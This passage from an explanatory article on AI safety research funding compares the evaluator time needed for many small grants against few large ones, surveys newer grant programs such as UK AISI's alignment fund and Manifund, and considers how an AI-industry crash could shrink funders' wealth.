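number of grants at $43,000 each = $40 million ÷ $43,000 ≈ 930

number of grants at $1 million each = $40 million ÷ $1 million = 40

At eight hours per grant, and not counting rejected applications, the small grants would take about 7,400 hours a year, or four people working full-time. Evaluators' time very likely limits small grants, though Parikh may be right that it doesn't limit giving away billions. A busy new donor has good reason to make 40 large grants instead.

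Newer programs suggest that funders do tend to go larger, or to attach conditions:

- Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. Its partner is Macroscopic Ventures, which Jonas Vollmer joined after closing Atlas.
- The British government's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, runs a fund for alignment research with £27 million available. It chose 60 projects in its first round from more than 800 applications.
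- Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000, which is close to the LTFF's size. But the AI company pays in credits for its own model-training service, and a researcher can't pay rent with those.
- Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* supported 18 organizations in its first nine months.

The closest substitute is Manifund, whose chosen grantmakers had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million by July 2026, averaging about $15,000. They reach people whom large funders miss, but an applicant has to interest one of the 22. The niche has more funders than it had in 2017, and a researcher with a good record has several places to apply, but there is still a gap for someone who needs $20,000 to find out whether they are good at safety research.

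Lundin argues that the coming money makes small grants more urgent. Large donors can only fund organizations that exist, and a pilot often can't run without a first $25,000. Mowshowitz also expects new donors to miss small and unusual opportunities by default. Both were promoting something that would benefit from this argument, but the arithmetic above supports it. Anyone who expects money to be plentiful in 2028 should probably spend more on new projects now, while organizations have time to grow.

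The money may also not last. Austin Chen asked people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One person got an estimate of 10 percent from Claude, Anthropic's model, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth in AI. If so, a crash would shrink the wealth of old and new funders alike. Another comment was that safety funding might be worth much less after such a crash, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. A small fund that had already promised stipends would still need the money, and Lundin's began with enough for about three months.
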